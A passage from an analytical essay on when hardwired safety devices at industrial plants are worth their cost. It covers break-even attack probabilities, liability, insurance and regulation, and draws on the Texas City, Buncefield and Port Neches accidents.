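If the plausible range runs from 0.01% to 1%, the threshold lies inside it and the owner has to compare the two possible mistakes. At 0.01%, the float switch avoids only $200 a year in expected losses, so buying it wastes $2,800 a year. At 1%, going without it costs an extra $17,000 a year on average. For the reactor, buying protection wastes $180,000 a year at 0.01%, and going without it costs an extra $1.8 million a year on average at 1%. An owner who thinks the two ends of the range are equally likely should pay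 for both the float switch and the reactor's protection.

Comparing the attack rate with the threshold can also weaken the case for a device. If an industry had 2,000 such tanks, an attack rate of 0.15% would mean three overflows a year. Ten years without an overflow would make it very likely that the past rate was below 0.015%, a tenth of the threshold. The float switch would then be worth its cost only if attacks became at least ten times as common. Steffenson's argument about AI gives a reason to think they might, though he offers no rate. Geer adds that long quiet periods lead people to assume they are safe and to depend more on the system, which can increase the loss from an eventual attack even while none occur.

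Geer also argues that nobody can estimate how much a society depends on its digital systems, because the dependencies are interlinked. If he is right, the loss is as uncertain as the probability. But a minimum loss may be enough for a decision. If the owner of the tank can document at least $2 million in damage, and the true figure is $20 million, the real threshold probability is 0.015% rather than 0.15%. Underestimating the loss makes the float switch look less worthwhile than it is, so if the lower figure justifies buying it, the true figure does too.

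Bridges and Mohandas use a similar test for ordinary accidents. In one of their examples, the decision to go without a safeguard remains valid until the accident frequency exceeds 155% of the estimate. That margin is narrow, since their sample risk matrix sorts frequencies into tenfold bands. The formula can also include their disproportion factor. A factor of 2 halves the float switch's threshold to 0.075%.

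### When an attack counts as certain

The fictional water utility that Ohrt and colleagues describe has no use for a threshold, because its staff treat an attack as nearly certain. Risk is usually consequence multiplied by likelihood, so with a likelihood of 1 the staff set risk equal to consequence. Yet Ohrt and colleagues also recommend a benefit-cost ratio. When the yearly amounts stay the same, that ratio is

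benefit-cost ratio = (yearly probability × loss avoided) / yearly cost

If the probability of an attack is set to 1, the ratio is 667 for the float switch and 1,000 for the reactor trip. Any measure that costs less than the loss would then pass, even one that cost $1.9 million a year to protect the $2 million tank, so an owner can't use the ratio to choose.

Part of the trouble is that "an attack" can mean several things. A utility of that size may be nearly certain to face stolen passwords or ransomware in its offices, but an attacker is much less likely to overdose its water this year. The period also matters, because a 95% chance of an attack at some point in 30 years is about 9.5% a year. At that rate the float switch still has a ratio of 63, but the $1.9 million measure has a ratio of 0.1 and fails.

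A team can reconcile the two approaches by assuming an attack when it decides what to study, then weighing how likely one is when it decides what to buy. CCE comes close to this. Its first phase sets likelihood aside, but for the fourth, Miller and Freeman suggest ranking protections partly by whether attackers have already used a technique and how difficult the attack would be, because both affect which route an attacker would try first.

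But that likelihood only compares one route with another once someone has decided to attack. The thorough cost-benefit analysis that Miller and Freeman ask for also needs the probability that someone will attack, and they don't explain where to get it. An analyst can avoid the problem by calculating the break-even probability, which makes the ratio equal to one. The senior managers who make the final decision can then judge whether the real probability is higher.

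The utility's staff could do the same. A relay that costs $150 a year and prevents $50,000 of damage to a well pump has a threshold of 0.3%. For purchases this cheap, assuming that an attack is certain probably does little harm. The same assumption could do a lot of harm at the reactor, where it would justify giving up almost any amount of throughput.

Some buyers don't use a ratio. *Improved Resilience through Simplicity in Power Automation, Control, and Protection* (Manson, 2023) cites a US Defense Department microgrid, a small local power system, that needed no specific return on investment because it was a resilience project. That makes sense once someone has decided that a base must not lose power, but it gives no reason to stop spending.

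### Accidents, errors and new hazards

The thresholds so far assume that the device only stops attacks. In the utility's case, Ohrt and colleagues note that the relay on a well pump also prevents someone from accidentally switching the pump on and off too quickly. A calculation that leaves this out undervalues the relay.

Joe Weiss, the control-system consultant, makes the same point about much larger losses in Control Global's *Engineering and network security*. His example is the 2005 explosion at BP's Texas City refinery, where a faulty level reading contributed to operators' wrong decisions. There was no attacker, and no firewall or network monitor would have detected the fault. A separate device that responded directly to the liquid could have acted on the true level, if someone had kept it working.

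To include these effects, the owner can change the top line of the formula:

break-even attack probability = (yearly cost + harm the device causes − accident losses it prevents) / loss avoided in an attack

Suppose the tank's level control fails once in ten years, and operators miss the alarm one time in ten. The tank would then overflow by accident once a century. Even without an attack, the float switch would save $20,000 a year, nearly seven times its cost.

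If the tank also has a programmable safety system that fails one time in 100, accidental overflows fall to once in 10,000 years. The float switch then saves only $200 a year, which lowers the break-even attack probability only slightly, from 0.15% to 0.14%. The security argument therefore matters most at plants with good programmable protection, which makes accidents rare but which an intruder may be able to switch off.

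Errors by a learned controller count as accidents here. Suppose the reactor's alarm and programmable safety system together fail to stop one dangerous error in 1,000. If the controller made a dangerous error once in ten years, the hardwired trip would prevent $20,000 of expected losses a year, a tenth of what it costs. If the controller made one every year, the trip would prevent $200,000 a year, enough to cover its cost even without any attack.

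The figure of one in 1,000 may also be too optimistic. Marx warns in *Is Digital Always Better?* that networked computers can bring one another down, even in a plant with no outside connection. If the alarm and the safety system fail together more often than the engineer assumed, the hardwired trip is worth more.

A new device can also cause harm. If the float on one of the utility's sewage pumps jams in the low position, the pump can't start and sewage may spill. Blocking remote commands to the chemical pumps means an operator who sees a dangerous reading can't stop a pump from the control room.

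For the storage tank, suppose the float jams once in 50 years and cuts off a supply that costs $100,000 to replace. That adds $2,000 a year to the cost of the switch and raises the original threshold from 0.15% to 0.25%.

### What else the money could buy

Danzig, Geer and Bochman would all give up some efficiency for security, but they differ in how much. Danzig, in *Surviving on a Diet of Poisoned Fruit* (2014), would do so only for critical systems. He would strip them down so that they do less and have fewer weak points, and add people or other non-digital checks. He would leave other systems unregulated. He told Walsh that he would let the power grid's operations go digital but keep at least some of its safety systems analog. In a plant, that would allow a learned controller with a relay beneath it.

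Bochman wants companies to consider the drawbacks of efficiency as well as its gains. In *A Primer*, Berinato summarises Bochman's proposal as unplugging some systems, automating less in places and putting trusted people back into the process. Bochman admits at the end of his article that this may look like a step backward, but he calls it "a smart engineering step forward" (quoted in NettedAutomation's *Great Article on Internet Insecurity*, 2018).

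Geer goes furthest, arguing for preserving manual and analog alternatives across society. He calls their inefficiency "a cheap price to pay for robustness and resilience" because the old equipment is already paid for and rebuilding it after a disaster would be unaffordable. He accepts that keeping the human skills can't be justified on a balance sheet. But in a plant, only the hardware is already paid for. The trip still costs the reactor's owner $200,000 of throughput every year.

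Others would rather improve digital defences. Waldo and Mansted (2019), in *Ending the Cybersecurity Arms Race*, a Microsoft-funded paper for Harvard's Belfer Center, agree that attackers will get into networks, but conclude that defenders should stop relying on separation and learn to detect and remove intruders before they do harm. This approach keeps the benefits of connection, and monitoring can also catch data thieves, whom a relay can't stop. But defenders have to act before the intruder sends the harmful command, because a vessel's pressure can pass its limit within seconds or minutes.

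The Atlantic Council's *Cybersecurity Strategy for the United States Part 2* (2026) recommends formal methods, which use mathematics to prove that software meets its specification, for companies where a cyber incident could be catastrophic. Many plants could share the expense. If verifying a trip program cost $5 million and 1,000 plants used it, each would pay $5,000. A programmable trip with verified software could also still spot a faulty transmitter. But the proof shows only that the software meets its specification. If the specification allows anyone with the right password to change the trip point, an intruder with that password can change it too.

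In 2015 the US military's research agency, DARPA, launched a $36 million programme to detect malicious activity from the heat, sound and other signals that digital hardware gives off, according to an article reposted by El derecho del ciberespacio (2016). Such a detector would not reduce the plant's efficiency, but by itself it would only warn people of an attack, not stop it.

An owner with these options should compare the trip with the best alternative, which may give a very different threshold from comparing it with doing nothing. Suppose the reactor's owner could spend $80,000 a year on monitoring and verified software that stopped 90% of the attacks in question, while the hardwired trip would stop 99% for $200,000. The trip costs $120,000 more and stops another 9% of attacks:

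$120,000 / (0.09 × $200 million) = 0.67% a year

That is nearly seven times the original threshold of 0.1%. If the digital defences stopped only half the attacks, the threshold would be 0.12%, and the trip would be almost as easy to justify as before.

Steffenson expects physical design to compare better over time, because digital defence needs ever more tools, analysts and monitoring. He gives no figures, but if the $80,000 grew by 10% a year, it would pass $200,000 in about ten years. He manages research on this kind of design at Idaho National Laboratory, so he has an interest in the conclusion. He also describes the redesign as a one-time investment, which doesn't fit a trip that reduces throughput every year. He still considers digital defence necessary and doesn't want owners to disconnect everything.

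Much therefore depends on what share of attacks the digital defences would stop, which is much harder to measure than a relay's failure rate. A technician can test a relay every year and count the faults, but attackers change their methods when a defence works. An owner can hire a red team, a group that attacks the plant's systems with permission, and see how far it gets. In *Surviving on a Diet of Poisoned Fruit*, a set of slides with the same title as his report, Danzig (2015) cites such teams' past successes as a reason to expect skilled attackers to prevail. If a red team reached the reactor's controls in five of ten attempts, the owner would have little reason to assume that the defences stop 90% of attacks.

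## Who pays when protection is removed or never built

The break-even probability for the reactor's trip was based on the whole $200 million loss, whoever suffered it, but the owner may bear much less. A company with only $20 million to lose can't pay more than that. The other $180 million is an external cost, a loss that falls on people who didn't make the decision that caused it. Workers may lose their health or their lives, neighbours may lose their homes, and insurers and taxpayers pay for part of the damage.

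Against the whole loss, the $200,000 a year of throughput that the trip costs gave a threshold of 0.1% a year. That is the right figure for society, but the owner gets a different one from the same division:

owner's break-even probability = $200,000 / $20 million = 1% a year

If the real chance lies between the two, the owner gains by removing a trip that is worth keeping. At 0.3% a year, removing it earns the owner $200,000 and adds $60,000 to the owner's expected losses, a net gain of $140,000. Other people's expected losses rise by $540,000 a year, so everyone together is $400,000 a year worse off, even though the owner estimated the risk correctly and did the arithmetic honestly.

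### Managers and vendors

The people who make or influence the decision may have even less at stake than the company. Suppose the plant's manager gets a bonus of 5% of any saving and would lose a job worth $500,000 after an accident. Suppose also that the vendor of the plant's learned controller gets 30% of the saving, under a contract that limits its liability to one year's fee.

| | Yearly gain without the trip | Loss in an accident | Break-even probability |
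|---|---|---|---|
| Society | $200,000 | $200 million | 0.1% a year |
| Owner, before paying the other two | $200,000 | $20 million | 1% a year |
| Manager | $10,000 | $500,000 | 2% a year |
| Vendor | $60,000 | $60,000 | 100% a year |

The figure for the vendor's break-even probability is too high, because an accident would also end the vendor's later fees and damage its reputation. If the vendor lost five more years of fees, the probability would be about 17%, which is still 170 times society's.

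After paying the manager and the vendor, the owner keeps only $130,000 of the gain, so its threshold falls to 0.65%. Sharing the gain makes the owner slightly more careful but gives two more parties a reason to recommend removal. A manager who leaves after three years would have less than a 1% chance of being there for the accident.

### When a company can't pay for the harm it causes

Economists call this the judgment-proof problem, because a company can't pay a court judgment with money it doesn't have. *The Judgment Proof Problem* (Shavell, 1986) gives the example of someone with $30,000 who might cause $100,000 of harm. That person treats the accident as if it would cost $30,000, and so takes too little care.

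Let x be the yearly spending on care, p(x) the yearly chance of an accident at that level of spending, L the harm and y the owner's assets. The best level of care for society minimises

x + p(x) × L

An owner who goes by averages, and whose assets are smaller than the harm, minimises

x + p(x) × y

Shavell leaves the form of p(x) open. Suppose that each additional $100,000 a year cuts the chance of an accident to a tenth, as another layer of protection might. It is worth spending more until the last dollar of care avoids one dollar of expected loss, and setting the derivative to zero gives

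p = $43,400 / loss borne

where $43,400 is $100,000 divided by the natural logarithm of 10. With the full $200 million at stake, the best accident rate is about once in 4,600 years. An owner with $20 million at stake stops at once in 460 years. That owner saves exactly $100,000 a year and makes the accident ten times as likely, which raises the expected harm by about $391,000 a year.

An owner with few enough assets has no financial reason to buy even the first layer of protection. If the accident would happen once a century without protection, the threshold is $4.3 million.

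The formula treats care as effort instead of money. *On the Judgment Proof Problem* (MacMinn, 2002) finds that the results depend on this assumption. An owner who spends money on a trip has less left for victims to claim, so if an accident happens, the victims bear part of the trip's cost. The effect is small for accidents this rare, and Shavell also judged it unimportant.

The legal rule matters more. Under strict liability, the owner pays for any accident it causes, but under a negligence rule it pays only if it took less than proper care. Suppose a trip that costs $200,000 a year lowers the chance of the $200 million accident from 1.5% to 0.6% a year. Under strict liability, the trip saves the owner 0.9% of $20 million, or $180,000, which is less than the trip costs. Under negligence, an owner with the trip owes nothing and an owner without it expects to lose 1.5% of $20 million, or $300,000,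 so the owner saves money by keeping the trip.

A court can find an owner negligent for removing a hardwired relay only if it considers the relay's trip part of proper care. Where industry practice accepts a programmable trip alone, the owner could owe nothing even if an intruder defeated the software.

### Texas City

Three industrial accidents give some evidence of who pays in practice. None of them involved AI.

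On 23 March 2005, operators at BP's Texas City refinery overfilled a distillation tower while restarting a unit. The tower's relief valves opened and sent liquid to a blowdown drum, a vessel that collects such releases, with a stack open to the air. The drum was too small for the flow, so liquid shot out of the stack. The vapour ignited, and the explosion killed 15 people and injured 180. The relief valves had protected the tower from overpressure, but the open stack exposed people nearby to the liquid and vapour it released.

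A flare would have burned the gas instead of releasing it. The U.S. Chemical Safety Board's *Refinery Explosion and Fire* (2007) lists several occasions on which BP, or Amoco, which owned the refinery until the two companies merged, could have replaced the drum or prepared to do so:

| Year | Opportunity | Outcome |
|---|---|---|
| 1991–92 | A plan to eliminate open stacks | Amoco gave it no separate funding, because regulators seemed unlikely to require closed systems |
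| 1993 | New sewers at every unit, and flares in place of all open stacks | Amoco declined to spend $400 million |
| 1997 | Corroded or worn equipment due for renewal | Amoco replaced the drum and stack but kept the open design |
| 2002 | A new flare line for a neighbouring unit, which could have been large enough for both | BP chose the smaller pipe and saved $150,000 |
| 2002–03 | A project to remove liquid streams from the drums and eventually the stacks themselves | The estimate rose from $6 million to $89 million, and BP narrowed the project to meeting a benzene limit |

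The $150,000 was the saving from a narrower pipe. Connecting the unit to a flare would have cost more. The refinery manager wanted to "bank the savings in 99.999 percent of the cases". The $400 million overstates the cost of protection, since much of it would have been spent on sewers.

Amoco's standard had barred new stacks of this kind since 1977 and required old ones to be replaced during major modifications. BP managers later said the standard didn't apply to the 1997 work because it was a replacement in kind. The Board found no such exemption in the standard.

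BP had the assets to pay legal claims. It set aside at least $1.6 billion for them and later paid a $50 million criminal fine. If the flare had cost the full $89 million, or about $9.1 million a year over 20 years, BP would have broken even on it at a yearly disaster probability of a little under 0.6%. In its *API OSHA Recommendation*, the Board counted eight serious incidents at the same blowdown system from 1994 to 2004. Two were fires, and in the other six a vapour cloud escaped but didn't ignite. If only one such incident in 100 became a disaster, the yearly chance of a disaster was about 0.7%. By this rough estimate, the flare was worth its price to BP's shareholders even without counting anyone else's losses.

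The incentives inside the company explain more. In 1999 BP's chief executive set a target of cutting cash costs by at least 25% in about three years. One refinery leader thought this was unsafe and refused to make the full cut, but Texas City came close to the target. Texas City's bonus scheme weighted cost at 50% and safety at 10%. For 2003 and 2004 the only safety measure in the scheme was the rate of recordable injuries, which leaves out deaths. BP's management rules also barred employees from substituting their own risk preferences for the shareholders'. An engineer who wanted a flare had to show that it would pay for itself, but nobody was measuring the risk it would have reduced.

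All 15 people who died were in or around trailers, which BP had placed there mainly because it was convenient for contractors working on another unit. The nearest trailer was 121 feet from the drum. The refinery required an analysis for any trailer within 350 feet of a process unit, but the team reviewing the first trailer had no training in the method and attached a drawing of the interior instead of an analysis. Nine more trailers arrived without any review. Moving the trailers would probably have saved more lives per dollar than the flare, and the only drawback would have been a longer walk for the contractors. Distance also protects people without any software, although it doesn't protect the plant.

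### Buncefield

The owners of Buncefield, a fuel depot north of London, had fitted the tank that overflowed on 11 December 2005 with a separate high-level switch. The switch was meant to close the incoming pipelines automatically, much like the float switch on Miller and Freeman's tank.

The COMAH Competent Authority's *Buncefield*, the British regulators' account of the causes, describes how the gauge and the switch failed. At 03:05 the tank's ordinary gauge stuck while petrol was still flowing in. The three alarms in the control room relied on that gauge, so none sounded. The switch had a lever for testing it, and a padlock held the lever in the working position. The switch's maker had not explained this to the installers, who thought the padlock was to prevent tampering and left it off. Without the padlock, the lever was either left in a position where the switch couldn't work or free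 to fall into it. Petrol began to spill at 05:37, and more than 250,000 litres had escaped by the time the vapour exploded at 06:01.

The depot had also been running closer to its limits. It handled four times as much fuel as in its early days, partly because it had taken over the business of the terminal next door, which closed in 2002. Supervisors were short of tank space and sometimes let the fuel level pass the high alarm, or even the alarm above it. They gave priority to two pipelines they didn't control, because they feared the operator would face a financial penalty for slowing them. Some of the gain from running the site with few staff went to the supervisors as overtime pay, so they resisted the hiring of another supervisor.

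But Buncefield is weak evidence that owners profit by going without protection. The missing part was a padlock, which would have cost little. The judge said the prosecution had not made cost cutting a major feature of its case, and he attributed the failings more to slackness, inefficiency and complacency.

The explosion injured more than 40 people and killed nobody, largely because it happened early on Sunday. The Environment Agency's *Buncefield 20 years since the incident that changed how we regulate* (2025) puts the cost at more than £1 billion and calls it still the UK's most costly industrial accident. Conrad (2008) reports how the official investigation broke down some of the losses:

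| Loss | Estimate | Who probably bore it at first |
|---|---|---|
| Insurance claims by businesses outside the site | About £500 million | Their insurers |
| Lost trade | £130–170 million | Local businesses |
| Added unemployment | £10 million | Workers and taxpayers |
| Emergency response | £7.4 million | Public bodies |

Some of these may overlap, since a business can insure against lost trade. The official total also includes losses to airlines, because the depot supplied jet fuel to Heathrow and Gatwick. At least £3 million of the emergency costs then passed from local bodies to central government.

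The companies responsible then bore much of the loss. According to Insurance Post's *Buncefield report*, the total consisted mainly of compensation claims against the site's operators, which were joint ventures between large oil companies that could pay. Liability therefore brought the operators' loss much closer to society's than it would have at a small independent depot. It helped people who lost their jobs less, and it can't undo the pollution of the groundwater.

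Criminal fines alone would have given the companies much less reason to pay for protection. The court fined five companies £9.5 million between them, about 1% of the £1 billion loss, according to IEMA's *Management flaws responsible for Buncefield oil depot disaster in 2005*. SHP reports that Total's share was £3 million and the site owner's was £1 million. If the five had owed only the fines, a safeguard costing £20,000 a year would have been worthwhile to them only if the chance of the accident it prevented was above 0.2% a year, compared with 0.002% if they had owed the full £1 billion.

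The five also included the maker of the switch and the company that installed it. A maker of level switches is very unlikely to have £1 billion to pay for the harm a faulty switch can do. Shavell's problem can therefore apply to a supplier even when the plant's owner is rich, and it would also apply to a small company that sells learned controllers.

### Port Neches and the order of payment

In November 2019 an explosion wrecked a chemical plant at Port Neches, Texas, and damaged homes around it. The plant's owner, TPC Group, filed for bankruptcy in June 2022 with claims from the explosion still outstanding. Residents then had to compete with the company's lenders for its remaining assets.

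Lenders whose loans are secured by a company's property are normally repaid first. Suppose a company is worth $150 million after an accident and owes $120 million to such lenders, and the victims' claims come to $200 million. The lenders get all their money back, and the victims share the remaining $30 million, or 15 cents for each dollar they claim. They get less if suppliers and other unsecured creditors also have claims.

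Borrowing can therefore make the judgment-proof problem worse. Before the accident, the same company might have had no debt and $150 million at risk. If it borrows $120 million against the plant and pays the money out to its shareholders, they have only $30 million left to lose. Their break-even probability for a trip that costs $200,000 a year rises from 0.13% to 0.67%. The lenders have little reason to insist on the trip either, because they expect to be repaid with or without it.

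Lawmakers could change this by letting accident victims claim ahead of secured lenders. A bank that stood to lose its $120 million would probably want to inspect the trip before lending, and would charge more for a plant without one. But careful owners would also pay more to borrow, at least until banks learned to distinguish them from careless ones.

### Making the owner face the whole loss

Compulsory insurance is the most direct way to make a small owner face a large loss. Suppose the owner with $20 million has a 0.5% chance each year of the $200 million accident without the trip, and a 0.005% chance with it. A fair annual premium for full cover would be $1 million without the trip and $10,000 with it. The owner would give up $200,000 of throughput to save $990,000 in premiums.

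The same owner has little reason to buy that policy voluntarily. Without insurance it expects to lose only $100,000 a year, since it can't lose more than it has. Nine-tenths of a full premium would pay for harm that would otherwise fall on someone else.

Compulsory liability insurance can also encourage owners to remove protection. If the insurer can't tell whether the trip is there, it has to charge everyone the same premium, and an insured owner who removes the trip keeps the $200,000 and risks nothing. Shavell notes that the Soviet Union banned liability insurance, apparently from a similar fear.

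Hardwired protection has an advantage with insurers. Shavell expects them to reward precautions they can verify cheaply, such as safety devices, more readily than behaviour such as staff training. An inspector can see a relief valve and read the date of its last test. It is much harder to judge whether a learned controller will behave well in an upset it hasn't encountered. But at Buncefield, an inspector who checked only that the tank had a high-level switch would have wrongly approved it. The insurer therefore also has to watch a test and check the state in which the tester leaves the device.

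Exclusions for cyberattacks create a larger gap. Many property and liability policies exclude physical damage from an attack, or cover it only for an extra charge. Insurers do this because the same malware could damage hundreds of plants at once, and premiums that cover scattered accidents would not cover the combined losses.

Suppose the reactor already has a good programmable safety system, so that without the trip the chance of an accident is only 0.005% a year and the chance of an attack is another 0.5%. If the policy covers both, the trip still saves the owner about $1 million in premiums. If it excludes attacks, the trip saves only about $10,000, and the owner would choose the extra throughput instead. The exclusion removes most of the financial reward for hardwired protection at the plants where that protection matters most for security. Under the exclusion, victims of an attack could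 claim only against the owner's $20 million.

An exclusion also gives the insurer and the owner grounds to dispute the cause of a loss. If a vessel bursts after its controller raised the pressure, the insurer may blame an intruder while the owner blames a bad model or a faulty transmitter. Hardwired devices leave few records that could settle the dispute.

Instead of requiring insurance, a government could require owners to have enough assets to pay for the worst accident. Shavell (2005), in *Minimum asset requirements and compulsory liability insurance*, points out that this can shut out companies that ought to be in the business. If the reactor has a 0.1% chance each year of an accident that does $200 million of harm, the expected harm is $200,000 a year, which many companies could afford without having $200 million. Courts can also make a parent company pay for harm its subsidiary causes.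 This helps if the parent has money and some control over the plant, and makes it harder for a large group to put its most dangerous plant into a small company.

### What a vendor's contract can do

An owner can remove part of the vendor's incentive to weaken protection by excluding from the fee any saving that comes from moving a trip, relief valve or interlock. A vendor with a 30% share would still earn $30,000 a year from the $100,000 that steadier control was worth on the 10-bar vessel, but nothing from using the operating margin kept for the vessel's protective devices.

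The contract could also subtract the cost of trips from the saving. If the controller saved $100,000 a year but caused one extra trip every five years at $1 million each, the plant would lose an average of $100,000 a year. A vendor paid on energy readings alone would still collect its fee in at least four of every five years.

Higher liability limits help less than they seem to. A vendor with $2 million in assets can sign a contract that makes it liable for $200 million, but it can't pay. The owner would have to ask for proof of insurance, which brings back the problem of cyber exclusions. Neighbours aren't party to the contract, so they benefit only if the law lets them claim under it or if it changes what the vendor does.

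### What a regulator can require

A regulator can order an owner to keep a trip, which works even if the owner has no money to lose. But the regulator has to know which trip to require and has to check that it is there.

In 1992 the US workplace safety agency, OSHA, cited the Texas City refinery because relief valves on another unit did not discharge to a safe place, and it named a flare as one acceptable remedy. Amoco contested the citation. OSHA withdrew it in 1994 after Amoco stated that it had analysed the conditions and that the hazards did not exist or had been corrected. The agreement allowed OSHA to inspect that analysis, but OSHA never did. EHS Today's *CSB* (2007) reports that the US Chemical Safety Board also faulted OSHA for not enforcing its process safety standard at such plants. OSHA concentrated its inspections on sites with high injury rates, and BP's bonus scheme also relied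 on injury rates, which are a poor guide to the risk of a rare explosion.

Regulators and the industry responded, and by April 2025 the Board had closed 25 of its 26 recommendations from the case, according to AIHA (2025). But the EPA's 2026 proposal to drop its safer-technology analysis for existing plants would leave more of these decisions to owners.

Even a well-enforced rule does only part of what liability does, because an owner who complies doesn't have to pay for the accidents that still happen. Shavell notes that too many owners may go into a dangerous business as a result. If the reactor has an accident once in 20,000 years with its trip, the remaining expected harm to outsiders is $9,000 a year. That is small, but it could be far larger at a plant with a less effective trip.

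### Utilities and their customers

An attack on an electric utility can cost its customers many times what it costs the company. The large utility that would have needed $72 million of relays against the Aurora attack would have spent about $7.3 million a year over 20 years. If an attack cut off 100,000 megawatt-hours of supply, the utility would lose $5 million on missed sales, assuming a margin of $50 per megawatt-hour. Its customers would lose $500 million in spoiled goods and stopped work, assuming a loss of $5,000 per megawatt-hour. The relays would cost the utility more than they saved it even if the attack came every year, but they would be worthwhile for customers if the chance of an attack were about 1.5% a year.

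Rate-setting can close this gap. In much of the United States, a state commission sets a utility's prices by a formula of this kind:

allowed revenue = operating costs + depreciation + allowed return × capital invested

If the commission accepts the relays as a reasonable investment, customers pay for them, at about $1.50 a year for each of five million customers. The people who would suffer the blackout then pay to prevent it, although they rely on the commission to judge whether the price is fair. The utility's shareholders cover the cost until the commission next sets rates, and may never recover it if the commission decides the relays were unnecessary. A utility that expects this may prefer to delay installing the relays.

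The formula can also lead to too much hardware. A utility earns a return on a relay but not on a well-trained operator, so it may propose the relay even where training would do more. Savings from a learned controller tend to go to customers when the commission next sets rates. This weakens the utility's motive to run closer to its limits, but also its motive to look for savings that carry no extra risk. If equipment is destroyed because it lacked protection, the commission may let the utility charge customers for replacing it, on top of the losses they bear from the blackout.

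### When protection has outside costs

Competition can pass the gains from running closer to a limit on to customers. If one plant removes a trip and earns another $200,000 a year, its owner keeps nearly all of it. But if 20 competing plants do the same, they produce more, the price falls, and most of the $4 million a year eventually goes to customers. This also puts pressure on a cautious owner who keeps the trip, because they have to sell at the lower price while still bearing the trip's cost.

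Customers benefit from lower prices, but people outside the plants bear more risk. At the earlier 0.3% annual chance per plant, with $180 million of outside harm per accident, the 20 plants would add $10.8 million a year to the expected losses of neighbours and others. Customers would gain less than half that amount. Even if their total gain exceeded those losses, a few cents off the price would not compensate a family living next to a plant.

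Wasted energy also harms people outside the plant. If the reactor's margin led to an extra 1,000 tonnes of carbon dioxide a year, and each tonne did $100 of damage, the trip would cost the public $100,000 a year on top of the owner's $200,000. The full calculation is

society's break-even probability = (owner's cost + outside cost of protection) / total loss avoided

which gives $300,000 / $200 million, or 0.15% a year instead of 0.1%. This makes the trip somewhat harder to justify, though still far easier than it looks to an owner with a threshold of 1%. An owner can also cut emissions in other ways first. The column at Yokkaichi used less steam with its interlocks still in place.

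Society's threshold would reach the owner's 1% only if the trip cost outsiders $1.8 million a year, nine times what it costs the owner. That is hard to imagine at a typical reactor but easier at a large generator, where a needless disconnection can help spread a blackout. A badly set relay would reach that figure if it tripped once in ten years and each trip cost other people $18 million. Above $1.8 million a year, the public would have more reason than the owner to want the relay changed, and the cheapest change would usually be a higher setting or a short delay.
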